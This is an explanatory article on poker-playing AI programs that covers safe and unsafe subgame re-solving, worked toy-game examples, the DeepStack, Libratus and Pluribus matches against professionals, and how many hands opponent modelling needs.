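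ReBeL solves this problem by stopping CFR after a randomly chosen round and assuming that everyone follows the strategies from that round. The program may play pure rock on one occasion and pure paper on another. Brown and colleagues proved that the mixture over all these occasions is close to an equilibrium if the network's values are accurate. ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 mbb/hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69.

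After every action, ReBeL uses Bayes' rule to update its opponent's range as if the opponent were using one of ReBeL's own intermediate strategies. If two opponents take the same actions in a hand, ReBeL treats them identically, however differently they played in earlier hands.

### When the assumed range is wrong

Researchers call re-solving unsafe when it treats an assumed range as correct. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a game called Coin Toss to show how much damage this can do. Player 1 sees how a coin has landed and player 2 does not. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns an average of 50 cents if it landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. Otherwise, player 2 guesses how it landed, and player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong. Player 2 does best by guessing heads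 a quarter of the time, which holds player 1 to an average of zero.

Suppose player 2 has a poor blueprint. After player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits the dollar. An ideal opponent would sell whenever the coin is heads and play on whenever it is tails, earning an average of 50 cents a game. The blueprint also includes a strategy for player 1, in which player 1 plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails.

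Unsafe re-solving assumes that player 1 follows that strategy. By Bayes' rule, player 1 then has heads 60% of the time when playing on, so player 2's new strategy is to guess heads every time. Player 1 can now sell every heads for 50 cents and win a dollar with every tails, which averages 75 cents, so the extra computation has made player 2 easier to beat.

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, had already found a safe method. At the start of the re-solved part of the game, it adds a choice for the opponent between playing on and opting out for a fixed payoff. The payoff for each hand the opponent might hold is the most they could have won with that hand against the agent's previous strategy. The program computes an equilibrium of this enlarged game and plays its own side of it.

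The agent could always keep its previous strategy, and the opponent would then win no more than the opt-out payoff with any hand. An equilibrium of the enlarged game is at least as good for the agent, so the opponent cannot gain from the change with any hand. Burch and colleagues proved that the change therefore cannot increase the agent's exploitability in the full game.

In Coin Toss, opting out is worth nothing to player 1 with heads and 50 cents with tails. If player 2 never forfeits, player 2 must guess heads between half and three quarters of the time to hold player 1 to those payoffs. An ideal opponent then averages between 25 and 50 cents. Player 2's worst case is the same as under the blueprint, and player 2 does not need to know how often player 1 plays on with each side of the coin.

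The river hand shows why the opt-out can stand in for a range. In equilibrium, a bettor who bets a winner averages 150 chips and a bettor who bluffs averages zero. Let these be the opt-out payoffs, and let the caller call with some probability $c$. To stop the bettor from gaining with either kind of hand, $c$ must satisfy

$$100(1-c)+200c\le 150\quad\text{and}\quad 100(1-c)-100c\le 0.$$

The condition for winners gives $c\le 1/2$ and the condition for bluffs gives $c\ge 1/2$, so the caller must call exactly half the time. Knowing the bettor's range did not rule out any calling frequency, but two values for the bettor's hands are enough to determine the equilibrium frequency. The calculation does not use the number of bluffs $k$.

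The calculation also produces a range for the imaginary bettor. The caller is willing to mix calls and folds only if this bettor plays on with losing hands half as often as with winning hands, which is the equilibrium ratio of 10 bluffs to 20 winners. This range is part of the solution, not an estimate of what the real bettor holds.

### DeepStack

DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues built for heads-up no-limit hold'em, applies this method at every decision and keeps no strategy for the whole game. Between decisions it stores only its own range and a counterfactual value for each hand the opponent might hold, which is what the opponent can expect to win if they have reached this point with that hand. When the cards are dealt, DeepStack's range is uniform and each value is what the opponent can expect to win after being dealt that hand.

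| Event | DeepStack's own range | Opponent's counterfactual values |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack acts | Bayes' rule, using the strategy it has just computed | Replaced with the values computed for the chosen action |
| New shared cards | Hands that the new cards make impossible drop out | Replaced with the values computed for those cards |
| The opponent acts | No change | No change |

Nothing changes when the opponent acts, although a human player would learn the most at that point, because the stored values serve as limits. An opponent who has committed to one action cannot expect more than when all their actions were still open, so the old value is still an upper limit for every hand. It is also no more than the opponent could have won by acting differently, which is the other condition the proof requires. In the river hand, a bettor can expect 150 chips with a winner and nothing with a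 loser before acting, and these remain the opt-out payoffs after the bet.

An opponent's bet affects DeepStack's play by changing the pot and the remaining actions, but DeepStack does not use it to estimate the opponent's cards. Because the update ignores the size of the bet, DeepStack never has to treat an unusual bet as a more familiar one.

DeepStack does need to track its own range, because how much the opponent can expect to win depends on what DeepStack might hold. It can work out this range without guessing, since it knows its own strategy.

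Calculating to the end of the hand would take too long except in its late stages, so DeepStack normally looks ahead only to the end of the current betting round. Neural networks then estimate the value of every hand for both players. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 10 million situations from the turn and one million from the flop, each with randomly chosen ranges, pot size and shared cards. DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes when it looks ahead. These two limits reduce each calculation to about 10 million decision points, which takes less than five seconds on one graphics card.

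Moravčík and colleagues proved that exploitability stays below $k_1\epsilon+k_2/\sqrt{T}$, where $\epsilon$ is a bound on the error in the networks' values, $T$ is the number of CFR iterations, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants for the game. They assumed that the look-ahead includes every bet size, so the proof does not cover the version that played the matches.

Each calculation uses many ranges for the opponent, because the networks need both players' ranges as input and CFR produces new ones in each of its 1,000 or more iterations. But these ranges come from the strategies CFR is testing, so they describe an imaginary opponent who is learning to play well.

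The one exception is DeepStack's first action in a betting round, when the look-ahead is largest and finding a suitable range from scratch takes many rounds of CFR. To speed this up, DeepStack uses an estimate of the opponent's range from its last calculation in the previous round. If the opponent has already acted in the new round, DeepStack deals the imaginary opponent a hand from a mixture that is 90% this estimate and 10% uniform. The imaginary opponent can still opt out, so the guarantee holds. If DeepStack acts first, it uses a faster method that 90% of the time forces the imaginary opponent to play on with a hand from the estimate. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

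*Student of Games* (2021) uses continual re-solving beyond poker, in a single learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information. The program again needs only its own range and the opponent's counterfactual values.

### How much safety is worth

Burch and colleagues tested both kinds of re-solving in Leduc hold'em, where exploitability can be measured exactly because the game is small. They computed an almost perfect equilibrium, discarded the strategy for the second betting round and had the program reconstruct it. As the program ran more rounds of CFR, exploitability kept falling towards zero with the safe method but levelled off at about 0.080 chips a hand with the unsafe one. The assumed range was essentially perfect, so the errors come from the problem seen in the river hand, where many strategies are equally good replies to the right range and most of them are exploitable.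 The safe method added about a tenth of a percent to the computing time.

They also started from a crude blueprint that ignored some differences between the shared cards and was exploitable for 0.382 chips a hand. Safe re-solving reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe re-solving left it at 0.39.

Results are less clear-cut in larger games. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in shortened forms of no-limit hold'em that end after the flop or the turn. The flop game has a small and a large version, which allow different bets. More buckets make a more detailed blueprint. The column for basic safe re-solving gives results for the method of Burch and colleagues, and the last column gives results for Brown and Sandholm's most refined method. All figures are in mbb/hand, and lower is better.

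| Game and number of buckets | Blueprint | Unsafe | Basic safe | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game, 200 | 88.7 | 14.7 | 60.2 | 9.6 |
| Small flop game, 2,000 | 37.4 | 4.0 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Small flop game, 30,000 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Large flop game, 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 179.6 | 49.1 |
| Large flop game, 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.2 | 101.7 | 37.2 |
| Large flop game, 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 23.1 | 8.8 |
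| Turn game, 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 454.9 | 113.3 |
| Turn game, 2,000 | 465.1 | 86.0 | 321.5 | 83.2 |
| Turn game, 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.3 | 251.8 | 70.7 |

Unsafe re-solving beats the basic safe method in eight of the nine tests, often by a wide margin. In the ninth, it makes a good blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. That blueprint was the best of the three for its game, so there was no reason to expect this result from it. A false range therefore usually does no harm, but occasionally it makes a strategy far more exploitable.

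The basic safe method does poorly because it protects against every hand the opponent might hold, including hands that a sensible opponent would already have folded. In their paper on Libratus, the program that beat four top professionals in 2017, Brown and Sandholm give the example of a seven and a two of different suits. This is the worst starting hand in heads-up hold'em, and a good player folds it at once. An opponent who plays it has already given up some expected winnings. The refined method takes account of that loss, so it can let the hand win a little more later and defend better against other hands.

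It also replaces the cautious opt-out payoffs with realistic estimates from the blueprint, which weakens the guarantee. For a closely related method, Brown and Sandholm proved that if no estimate is off by more than Δ, the result is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy available. These estimates can be accurate even when the blueprint is poor. In one flop game, a simplified version 0.02% the size of the original gave player 1 a strategy that an ideal opponent could beat by 112 mbb/hand, but it estimated the game's value to player 2 at 35 mbb/hand, close to the true value of about 37. If this holds more widely, it is a practical reason to start from values rather than ranges.

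Libratus used this kind of safe re-solving from the turn onwards. It also re-solved after every later bet by the opponent, using the exact bet size, a method Brown and Sandholm call nested solving. Earlier programs rounded an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size in their blueprint. In a test where one player could make a bet that the other's blueprint lacked, rounding was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/hand, almost twice what a player loses by folding every hand. Nested solving reduced this to between 119 and 150 mbb/hand. The unsafe version was exploitable for 148, so in this test responding to the actual bet size mattered far more than whether the solving was safe.

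### Programs that keep the assumption

Two years after Libratus, Brown and Sandholm went back to an assumed range for Pluribus, their program for six-player poker. Pluribus keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, for every player including itself (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). At the end of each betting round, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, assuming that everyone has followed the strategy Pluribus computed for them.

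Pluribus's developers give two reasons for using what they call unsafe re-solving. When done carefully, it tends to win more in direct play than the safe methods. It is also about four times as fast with six players, because most players fold most hands immediately and the program can skip any hand with zero probability. The safe methods' guarantee applies only to two-player zero-sum games, so Pluribus gave up less by not using them.

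To limit the risk, Pluribus starts each calculation from the beginning of the current betting round rather than from the latest action. The simulated opponents can then change what they did earlier in the round, and the assumed range is fixed only up to the last shared card. Pluribus also calculates how it would act with every hand it might hold before it acts with the one it has. Brown and Sandholm point out that if a player bets only with the best possible hand, everyone else will fold.

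A poker program can list every private hand its opponent might hold. Some other games have too many possibilities for this, so recent programs train neural networks to infer the hidden information. One such program, Ataraxos, plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the ranks of their pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes how, before each move, Ataraxos uses a belief network to sample arrangements of the hidden pieces and then plays out possible continuations from them. The network learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself, so it estimates every opponent's pieces as if that opponent played like Ataraxos. Ataraxos nevertheless plays at a superhuman level.

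Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, offer a possible explanation for why such programs get away with it. Like Ataraxos, their method keeps the new strategy close to a reference strategy by charging a penalty for moving away from it. If the reference is exploitable for $\epsilon$ and the penalty has weight $\eta$, they prove that re-solving the whole game gives a strategy exploitable for at most

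$$\epsilon+R\sqrt{\frac{4\epsilon}{\eta}},$$

where $R$ is the largest payoff in the game. A good reference strategy has a small $\epsilon$, so the calculation cannot move far enough to do much harm. The proof is weaker than the one for the opt-out, though. If the program re-solves only part of the game from an assumed range, the limit applies within that part, and exploitability in the full game can still go above it.

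Kubicek and colleagues also adapted the opt-out to games that are too large to list. A small temporary network learns when the imaginary opponent should play on, and another network supplies likely hidden states. In small games where exploitability could be measured, the method greatly improved weak strategies and barely harmed strong ones. In the guessing game Battleship, a program that re-solved during play won more than 80% of its games against one that did not.

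### When the real range is worth having

An agent does not need to estimate its actual opponent's cards to play close to an equilibrium. A precomputed strategy already incorporates the inference, and safe re-solving instead uses a value for each of the opponent's possible hands. ReBeL, Pluribus and Ataraxos all maintain beliefs about hidden cards or pieces, but they derive these beliefs from their own strategies, so the beliefs would be the same against anyone who took the same actions.

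An agent that wants to win more than this can use the opponent's real range. In the river hand, folding to every bet wins more than the equilibrium reply if the bettor bluffs too little, and less if the bettor bluffs too much. Burch and colleagues reach a similar view from their Leduc tests, where unsafe re-solving won about 0.004 chips a hand more than safe re-solving when the opponent played the assumed strategy. They suggest using unsafe re-solving only with reliable information about how the opponent plays earlier in the hand. A single bet can't provide that information, because what it implies about the player's cards depends on how often the player bluffs, which an agent can learn only from other hands.

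## How have programs that ignore their opponents' tendencies done against professionals?

Three programs that do not adapt to individual opponents have beaten professional poker players. DeepStack did so in late 2016 and Libratus in January 2017, both in two-player games. Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 at six-player tables, in two trials with different mixes of humans and programs.

| Trial | Professionals | Hands | Program's win rate (mbb/hand) | 95% margin |
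|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, heads-up | 33 | 44,852 | 486 | ±40 |
| Libratus, heads-up | 4 | 120,000 | 147 | about ±80 |
| Pluribus, one copy with five humans | 13 | 10,000 | 48 | ±49 |
| Pluribus, five copies with one human | 2 | 10,000 | 33 | ±29 |

Professionals consider 50 mbb/hand a good margin. The programs cannot be ranked by their win rates, because each program played different people under different rules.

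### DeepStack and 33 volunteers

DeepStack recomputes its strategy at every decision, but it always assigns the same probabilities to actions in the same situation. Moravčík and colleagues therefore call its strategy static, even though the actions are random. DeepStack did not adjust its play based on what an opponent had done in earlier hands.

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 players from 17 countries, all of whom described themselves as professionals. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands online, in up to four games at once. The only prizes were 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the top three finishers.

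DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/hand in chips. AIVAT, a method that subtracts estimated luck, put the figure at 486 ± 40. The correction mattered even more for individual players. Martin Sturc, who took first prize, won 515 mbb/hand in chips from DeepStack, but AIVAT estimated that without luck he was losing 70 ± 119.

Only 11 players completed their 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline. DeepStack beat these 11 by an average of 394 mbb/hand, and only Sturc's result was not statistically significant. The median finisher lost 212 mbb/hand, and two lost just over 1,000. DeepStack played the same strategy against all of them, so the differences come from how much each player lost through their own mistakes.

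Going by the published results for each player, the other 22 players together lost about 740 mbb/hand, nearly the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. Some may have been weak players, and some may have stopped trying, since the prizes gave players who were far behind little reason to play carefully. The overall figure of 486 therefore probably overstates what DeepStack would win from professionals who tried hard throughout.

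A good match result is also weak evidence that a strategy has no weaknesses. Two earlier programs, Slumbot and Act1, finished within 20 mbb/hand of each other when they played head to head, but both lost heavily to a test program called local best response. This program is given the exact probability of each action its opponent might take. It uses these to calculate which hands the opponent is likely to hold, then picks the action that would win most if nobody bet again. It won up to 4,020 mbb/hand from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1. Against DeepStack it lost more than 350 mbb/hand at every setting that Moravčík and colleagues tried, though the test can't rule out weaknesses it didn't find.

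### Libratus and a team of specialists

Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in heads-up play. Libratus faced four specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who played 120,000 hands over 20 days at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. Each was guaranteed $20,000 from a pool of $200,000, and the remaining $120,000 was split according to how much better each player did than the worst of the four.

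To reduce luck, the organisers put the professionals in pairs and dealt the same cards twice, as Carnegie Mellon University explained beforehand. One player in each pair received the cards that Libratus held against the other, and one of the two played in a separate room. The organisers did not use AIVAT.

Libratus won by 1,766,250 chips, or 147 mbb/hand at a big blind of 100 chips. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002 if hands are treated as independent, which implies a standard error of roughly 40 mbb/hand. Libratus also beat each player individually. Kim came closest, losing fewer than 86,000 chips according to TribLIVE's *No bluff supercomputer outwits humans in poker rematch*. If the four played equal numbers of hands, Kim lost about 29 mbb/hand and the other three averaged about 187. Without any correction for luck, the margin of error on 30,000 hands is close to ±150 mbb/hand,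 so a player equal to Libratus could easily have had Kim's result.

Libratus had very little information about its human opponents. In *Science AMA Series*, a public question-and-answer session, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said that during a hand it received its own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. It kept no statistics on its opponents and ignored their cards even when a showdown revealed them. The two sides also agreed that Libratus would not use the time a player took to act, although the humans could use Libratus's timing.

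### How the professionals looked for weaknesses

Les and Kim had been on the team that beat Claudico, Libratus's predecessor, in 2015. According to Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI*, Les later said that Claudico limped (called the big blind before the flop instead of raising) with too many bad hands. Its limps therefore showed that its cards were often weak. Les added that a human playing a program can exploit a weakness as hard as possible without worrying about looking ridiculous.

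The team tried the same approach with Libratus. The university gave them a record of each day's hands, and they spent their evenings searching it for weaknesses in Libratus's play. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports that they had cut Libratus's lead to about 50,000 chips by the end of the sixth day. They then decided to three-bet every hand, meaning they would re-raise whenever Libratus raised before the flop. Les said they had reason to believe one particular size of re-raise would work well.

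The plan had some basis. Libratus normally played the first two betting rounds from its blueprint, where it still rounded unfamiliar bets as earlier programs had. A player who found a size that Libratus rounded badly could have used it repeatedly. But the professionals lost heavily with the new strategy, though Les and Kim also thought they had been unlucky. In *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* (Aupperlee, 2017), Kim said that whenever they thought they had found a weakness, either it had never been one or Libratus had fixed it.

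The professionals had trouble telling these two cases apart. At home they play with a heads-up display, software that shows statistics on each opponent, but they did not have it in Pittsburgh. McAulay told Engadget that without the numbers they could never be sure whether Libratus was really folding less or they were being paranoid. They waited for a larger sample before changing their plan, and McAulay said the delay cost them a lot of money.

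Libratus did not adapt to the players' individual styles or play differently against each of them, though some of them came to believe it did. Les told TribLIVE that it felt like a tougher opponent every day, and the scores seem consistent with that. Assuming an even pace of 6,000 hands a day, Libratus won about 14 mbb/hand over the first six days and about 204 over the rest. But the margins of error are roughly ±135 and ±90, and splitting the match when the humans were doing best exaggerates the change. The professionals also switched to a losing strategy at that point, and Kim admitted to making big mistakes late in the match out of frustration.

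Sandholm also noticed that the professionals began to play more aggressively early in the hand. He thought they wanted to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus computed its strategy during play (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*). But the professionals never found a strategy that won consistently, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*.

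### The overnight repairs

Libratus changed during the match, and its opponents' behaviour influenced how. Every night, a part of the program called the self-improver identified the bet sizes that the four humans together had used most in the first betting round. It chose three, giving priority to sizes that were both common and far from any in the blueprint, and computed a new strategy for responding to each. Brown and Sandholm settled on three because their supercomputer could fix about that many holes in the strategy to reasonable accuracy in 24 hours. If the calculation for a bet size had settled by morning, they added the result to the blueprint. Aupperlee reports that large holes sometimes took more than one night.

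The developers insist that Libratus's repairs differ from opponent modelling. In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, Sandholm writes that modelling makes a strategy specific to one opponent and tends to open it to counter-exploitation. He calls Libratus's repairs "universal" because they bring the strategy closer to an equilibrium and so help against anybody. Yet Brown and Sandholm (2017) write in the abstract of *Libratus* that the module augments the blueprint "based on opponent behavior".

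Libratus tracked one of its opponents' tendencies, how often they used each bet size, but only to decide where to spend its computing time. It chose its response by solving for an equilibrium, without estimating which hands these humans were betting. If two teams used the same three unusual bet sizes equally often, one only with strong hands and the other mostly as bluffs, Libratus would compute the same repairs to its strategy against both. An agent that modelled its opponents would fold more to the first team and call more against the second.

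That holds for one of the two forms of repair. In the safer form, the calculation let the imaginary opponent choose between the new bet size and an ordinary one. The other form left out the ordinary size. The imaginary opponent then had to use the new size for every hand it wanted to bet at that point, so Libratus prepared for that whole range. This works well against people who bet that way, but could fail against someone who saves the size for a few special hands. Brown and Sandholm concede that this form is riskier and could even count as exploitative. To limit the risk, Libratus used the result only if the opponent chose that bet size most of the time.

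The second form is opponent modelling, though very limited, because it relies on an observed habit and would be unsafe if the habit changed. Brown and Sandholm seem to allow for this when they write that "to a first approximation" Libratus did not exploit its opponents. They do not report how often Libratus used each form. They also did not play the match with the self-improver switched off, so nobody knows how much of the 147 mbb/hand came from the repairs.

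### Pluribus at a table of six

Pluribus plays a fixed strategy that takes no account of its opponents' observed tendencies. Computing its blueprint strategy took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. Pluribus follows the blueprint for most of the first betting round and re-solves after that.

Early in a hand, Pluribus has to stop its calculation before the end, and the outcome from there depends on how everyone plays the rest of the hand. Brown and Sandholm point out that a program assuming one fixed continuation could settle on predictable play that its opponents could exploit. To guard against this, Pluribus lets every simulated player, itself included, choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the other three each favour a different action (folding, calling or raising) by multiplying its blueprint probability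 by five, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to one.

Brown and Sandholm derived the last three from Pluribus's own blueprint, and Pluribus uses the same set of four against every opponent in every hand. The three look a little like a nit, a calling station and a maniac, but they don't model any actual player.

In the first trial, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five humans at a time. They were drawn from 13 players who had each won at least $1 million as professionals, including Les, Kim, McAulay and Chou. Everyone kept the same alias throughout, so the humans could track each other's tendencies, and they knew which player was Pluribus. Players earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand. The rate was $1+0.005X$ dollars, where $X$ was the player's luck-adjusted win rate in mbb/hand, limited to between −120 and 120. The organisers divided any excess among the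 players so that the total came to $50,000.

Pluribus's win rate, estimated with AIVAT, was 48 mbb/hand with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate for six-player poker against elite professionals, but the evidence that it is above zero is fairly thin. They report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test of whether Pluribus was winning. The two-tailed test that the DeepStack team used would give about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The analysis leaves out 13 extra hands that the humans played. Including them would have raised the win rate to 50.9, so a handful of hands could still move the average by about 3 mbb/hand.

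Results for individual participants are too noisy to be useful. Brown and Sandholm could apply only a weaker correction for luck to these results, because AIVAT requires a player's strategy as input and Pluribus was hardly involved in most of a human's hands. The player with the most hands, 9,121, won 142 mbb/hand with a standard error of 86. The data don't show whether Pluribus won evenly from the whole group or mainly from a few people.

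In the second trial, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, who have both won several major titles, played 5,000 hands each from home. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000. The copies could not collude because they had no information about who was in the other seats. To reduce the noise further, the researchers replayed every hand with a sixth copy in the human's place and subtracted that copy's result from the human's. The sixth copy should average zero, since all six seats use the same strategy.

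The humans lost an average of 33 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 15. Elias lost 40 and Ferguson 25, and Ferguson's result on its own is not statistically significant. Brown and Sandholm suggest that Ferguson's smaller loss may come from luck, skill or a cautious style that favoured folding in difficult situations.

### Why Pluribus does not adapt

Brown and Sandholm accept that an agent could start from an equilibrium and gradually shift towards exploiting the weaknesses it sees. They give two reasons for not doing this. Outside certain restricted methods, an agent that leaves the equilibrium becomes exploitable itself, because its opponents can change strategy at any moment. Existing ways of exploiting opponents also need too many hands to compete with human ability, except in small games.

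The second reason fits the conditions of the trial well. Seven of the 13 professionals played fewer than 2,600 hands, and one played only 488. Players fold most hands at their first decision in six-player poker, so even those hands would have provided little evidence of how someone plays the turn or the river.

The first reason is stronger in heads-up play than at a six-player table. A heads-up agent that leaves its equilibrium strategy gives up a guarantee. Pluribus had no such guarantee, because its methods are not proven to find an equilibrium with more than two players, and even an equilibrium would not protect it. Adapting could still have made Pluribus easier to beat, but the fixed version was not proven safe.

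In earlier tests, Libratus's bare blueprint lost to an older program, Baby Tartanian8, by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand. When Brown and Sandholm removed some of the blueprint's rarest actions in the later rounds, it won by 18 ± 21 mbb/hand. They say that this kind of pruning tends to win more from programs that don't adjust, but makes the strategy more predictable and so more exploitable. The full version of Libratus that faced the humans did not prune its later rounds this way.

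### What the matches did not measure

These matches measured how much a fixed strategy wins, but not how much more an adaptive one might have won by exploiting its opponents. DeepStack won 212 mbb/hand from its median finisher, but nobody knows whether a best response to that player would have won slightly more or many times as much.

A direct comparison would have the same people play both versions of a program without knowing which was which. If results were measured only by chips won, detecting a difference of 50 mbb/hand would take about 520,000 hands with each version. With a correction for luck as good as DeepStack's, it would take about 12,000 with each, so a trial of DeepStack's size could have included the comparison. The teams needed only one version because they were testing whether a program could beat professionals at all.

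The Libratus match also shows how an adaptive program could have gone wrong. The professionals played more or less normally for six days, then began re-raising every hand. A program relying on a model of their play in the first 36,000 hands would have treated each re-raise as a sign of strong cards and folded too often, at least until the model was updated. Libratus avoided this problem because it had no such model. But re-raising every hand is a large and obvious mistake, and a program that detected it quickly might have won even more than Libratus did.

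The matches also do not settle whether people could learn to beat these programs with more time. Brown and Sandholm note that top players of the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft 2* lost to programs at first but learned to beat them with experience. They suggest that those programs were vulnerable because their training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. If so, DeepStack and Libratus should be harder to beat, because they approximate an equilibrium in a two-player game. The explanation is less reassuring for Pluribus, which the professionals had only 12 days to study.

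### Why the guarantee fails with three or more players

In a heads-up game, a player can pick any equilibrium strategy without knowing which one the opponent has picked. In Kuhn poker, for example, player 1 can use any allowed value of α and the two players' strategies still form an equilibrium. This is no longer true with a third player. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which every player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any of the infinitely many ways to space the players evenly is an equilibrium. If each player works out a different equilibrium and takes a position from it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced.

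A smaller game shows how this can lose chips. Three players each choose heads or tails at the same time. If all three match, no chips change hands. Otherwise the odd one out pays half a chip to each of the others. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, because anyone who switches alone loses a chip. Everyone choosing tails is also an equilibrium, and so is everyone tossing a coin. The table gives player 1's average result in chips per round.

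| Player 1's strategy | Others both choose heads | Others both choose tails | Others each toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

In the top row, player 1 follows the heads equilibrium. If the other two follow the tails equilibrium, all three are playing equilibrium strategies, but player 1 loses a chip every round.

In the bottom row, player 1 follows the coin-tossing equilibrium, which averages zero if the others do the same. If one of them switches to always choosing heads, everyone still averages zero. If both switch, player 1 loses an average of half a chip a round and they win a quarter each. An equilibrium ensures only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so it doesn't protect player 1 when both opponents change. They don't need to cooperate, since two people who each happen to like choosing heads would do the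 same damage. No strategy can reduce player 1's worst-case average loss below half a chip a round, so none guarantees breaking even in this game.

Equilibria are also harder to compute in games with three or more players. Nobody knows an efficient general method, and Brown and Sandholm write that the best complete algorithm works only for games with a handful of strategies per player. They therefore designed Pluribus to beat strong humans consistently rather than to find a particular game-theoretic solution.

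Ganzfried concludes instead that modelling opponents matters more with several players, because an equilibrium strategy is no longer a safe default. The coin game supports this. Suppose that whenever the other two players made the same choice in the last round, player 1 copies it. Against two players who always choose heads, this raises player 1's average from −1/2 to zero. But if the other two notice and switch sides together every round, player 1 loses one chip each time, twice the average loss from tossing a coin.

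Ganzfried has also proposed a compromise called a safe equilibrium. The agent assumes that its opponents act rationally with some probability $p$ and might otherwise do anything, including whatever hurts the agent most. If $p=1$, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and if $p=0$, it is the strategy with the best worst case. For a simplified example in the coin game, suppose the other two players follow the heads equilibrium with probability $p$ and otherwise both do their worst. Player 1 then averages $-(1-p)$ by always choosing heads and $-1/2$ by tossing a coin, so heads is the better choice when $p$ is above one half. The method does not specify $p$, which an agent would most naturally estimate from how its opponents have played.

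Pluribus won at six-player poker without a guarantee, an opponent model or an estimate of $p$. Poker may be less risky for such a program than the coin game, because most players fold early, leaving only two in many hands, and the rules forbid deliberate collusion. Brown and Sandholm also told the participants not to collude, and the participants did not know who was behind each alias. Opponents could still have hurt Pluribus jointly by accident, but they had little chance to do it on purpose.

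As in the coin game, a human among five copies of Pluribus is like a player who chooses heads when everyone else has settled on tails. Ferguson and Elias could have lost partly because their habits did not suit that table, even if the same habits would do well against other people. In the trial with five humans, Pluribus was the outsider and still came out ahead. This trial is better evidence that a fixed strategy can cope with unfamiliar opponents, although the margin of error on its result reaches zero. The result does not contradict Ganzfried's argument, because no program that modelled its opponents played at the same tables.

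## How does an agent learn an opponent's tendencies, and how many hands does it take?

Brown and Sandholm left opponent modelling out of Pluribus partly because the existing methods needed too many hands. The number of hands needed depends on how much an agent assumes about its opponent before play begins. An agent that only counts what it sees can take hundreds of thousands of hands to learn the best reply to a simple opponent in a toy game. An agent that picks from a list of ready-made strategies may settle on one within 20 hands, but its choice may be wrong.

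### What the agent gets to see

An agent sees every action its opponent takes, but it often doesn't see the opponent's cards when a hand ends in a fold, and without the cards the actions can be ambiguous. In the river hand, a bettor who bets all 20 winning combinations and five losing ones bets 62.5% of the time, and so does a bettor who bets 15 winners and 10 losers. The caller should fold against the first bettor, who is bluffing on one bet in five, but calling the second, who is bluffing on two in five, wins 20 chips on average.

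The caller sees the cards behind a bet only by calling, which loses 40 chips on average against the player with five bluffs. Folding saves those chips, but the caller then misses the showdowns that would test the read. The caller still sees the hands that the bettor checks. In this simplified hand, those are enough to test the read, because the caller knows that the bettor starts with 20 winners and 20 losers. In a real game, the agent also has to estimate which hands an opponent brings to the river, and these depend on how the opponent played earlier.

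Southey and colleagues found that Vexbot, a program that models opponents from observed frequencies, could come to predict that its opponent would always show a winning hand. It then folded so often that it never saw the hands that would have corrected the prediction. The opposite mistake is easier to recover from, because an agent that overestimates how often an opponent bluffs keeps calling and seeing the opponent's cards.

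In Texas hold'em, an agent will almost never face the same information set twice against one opponent. It therefore has to apply what it saw in one situation to others that seem similar, and someone has to decide which situations count as similar.

### How many hands one frequency takes

Take the simplest version of the problem, in which the agent only wants to know whether a bettor in the river hand bluffs too little. The equilibrium bettor ($k=10$) bets 30 of 40 combinations, or 75%. The bettor with $k=5$ bets 62.5%. After $n$ river spots of this kind, the standard error of the equilibrium bettor's observed frequency is $\sqrt{0.75\times 0.25/n}$. Two standard errors equal the gap of 12.5 percentage points when

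$$n=\frac{4\times 0.75\times 0.25}{0.125^2}=48.$$

Even 48 spots is an optimistic estimate, because a bettor whose true frequency is 62.5% will have an observed frequency above 62.5% about half the time. An agent that waits for a gap of two standard errors would therefore miss this player about half the time. Putting the dividing line two standard errors away from both frequencies takes about 215 spots.

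The number of hands depends on how often the spot comes up, which varies with the players. For illustration, if it came up once in 20 hands, 48 spots would take 960 hands and 215 would take 4,300. If it came up once in 50 hands, they would take 2,400 and 10,750. By comparison, only 11 of DeepStack's 33 opponents played 3,000 hands. An agent also needs to learn many other frequencies.

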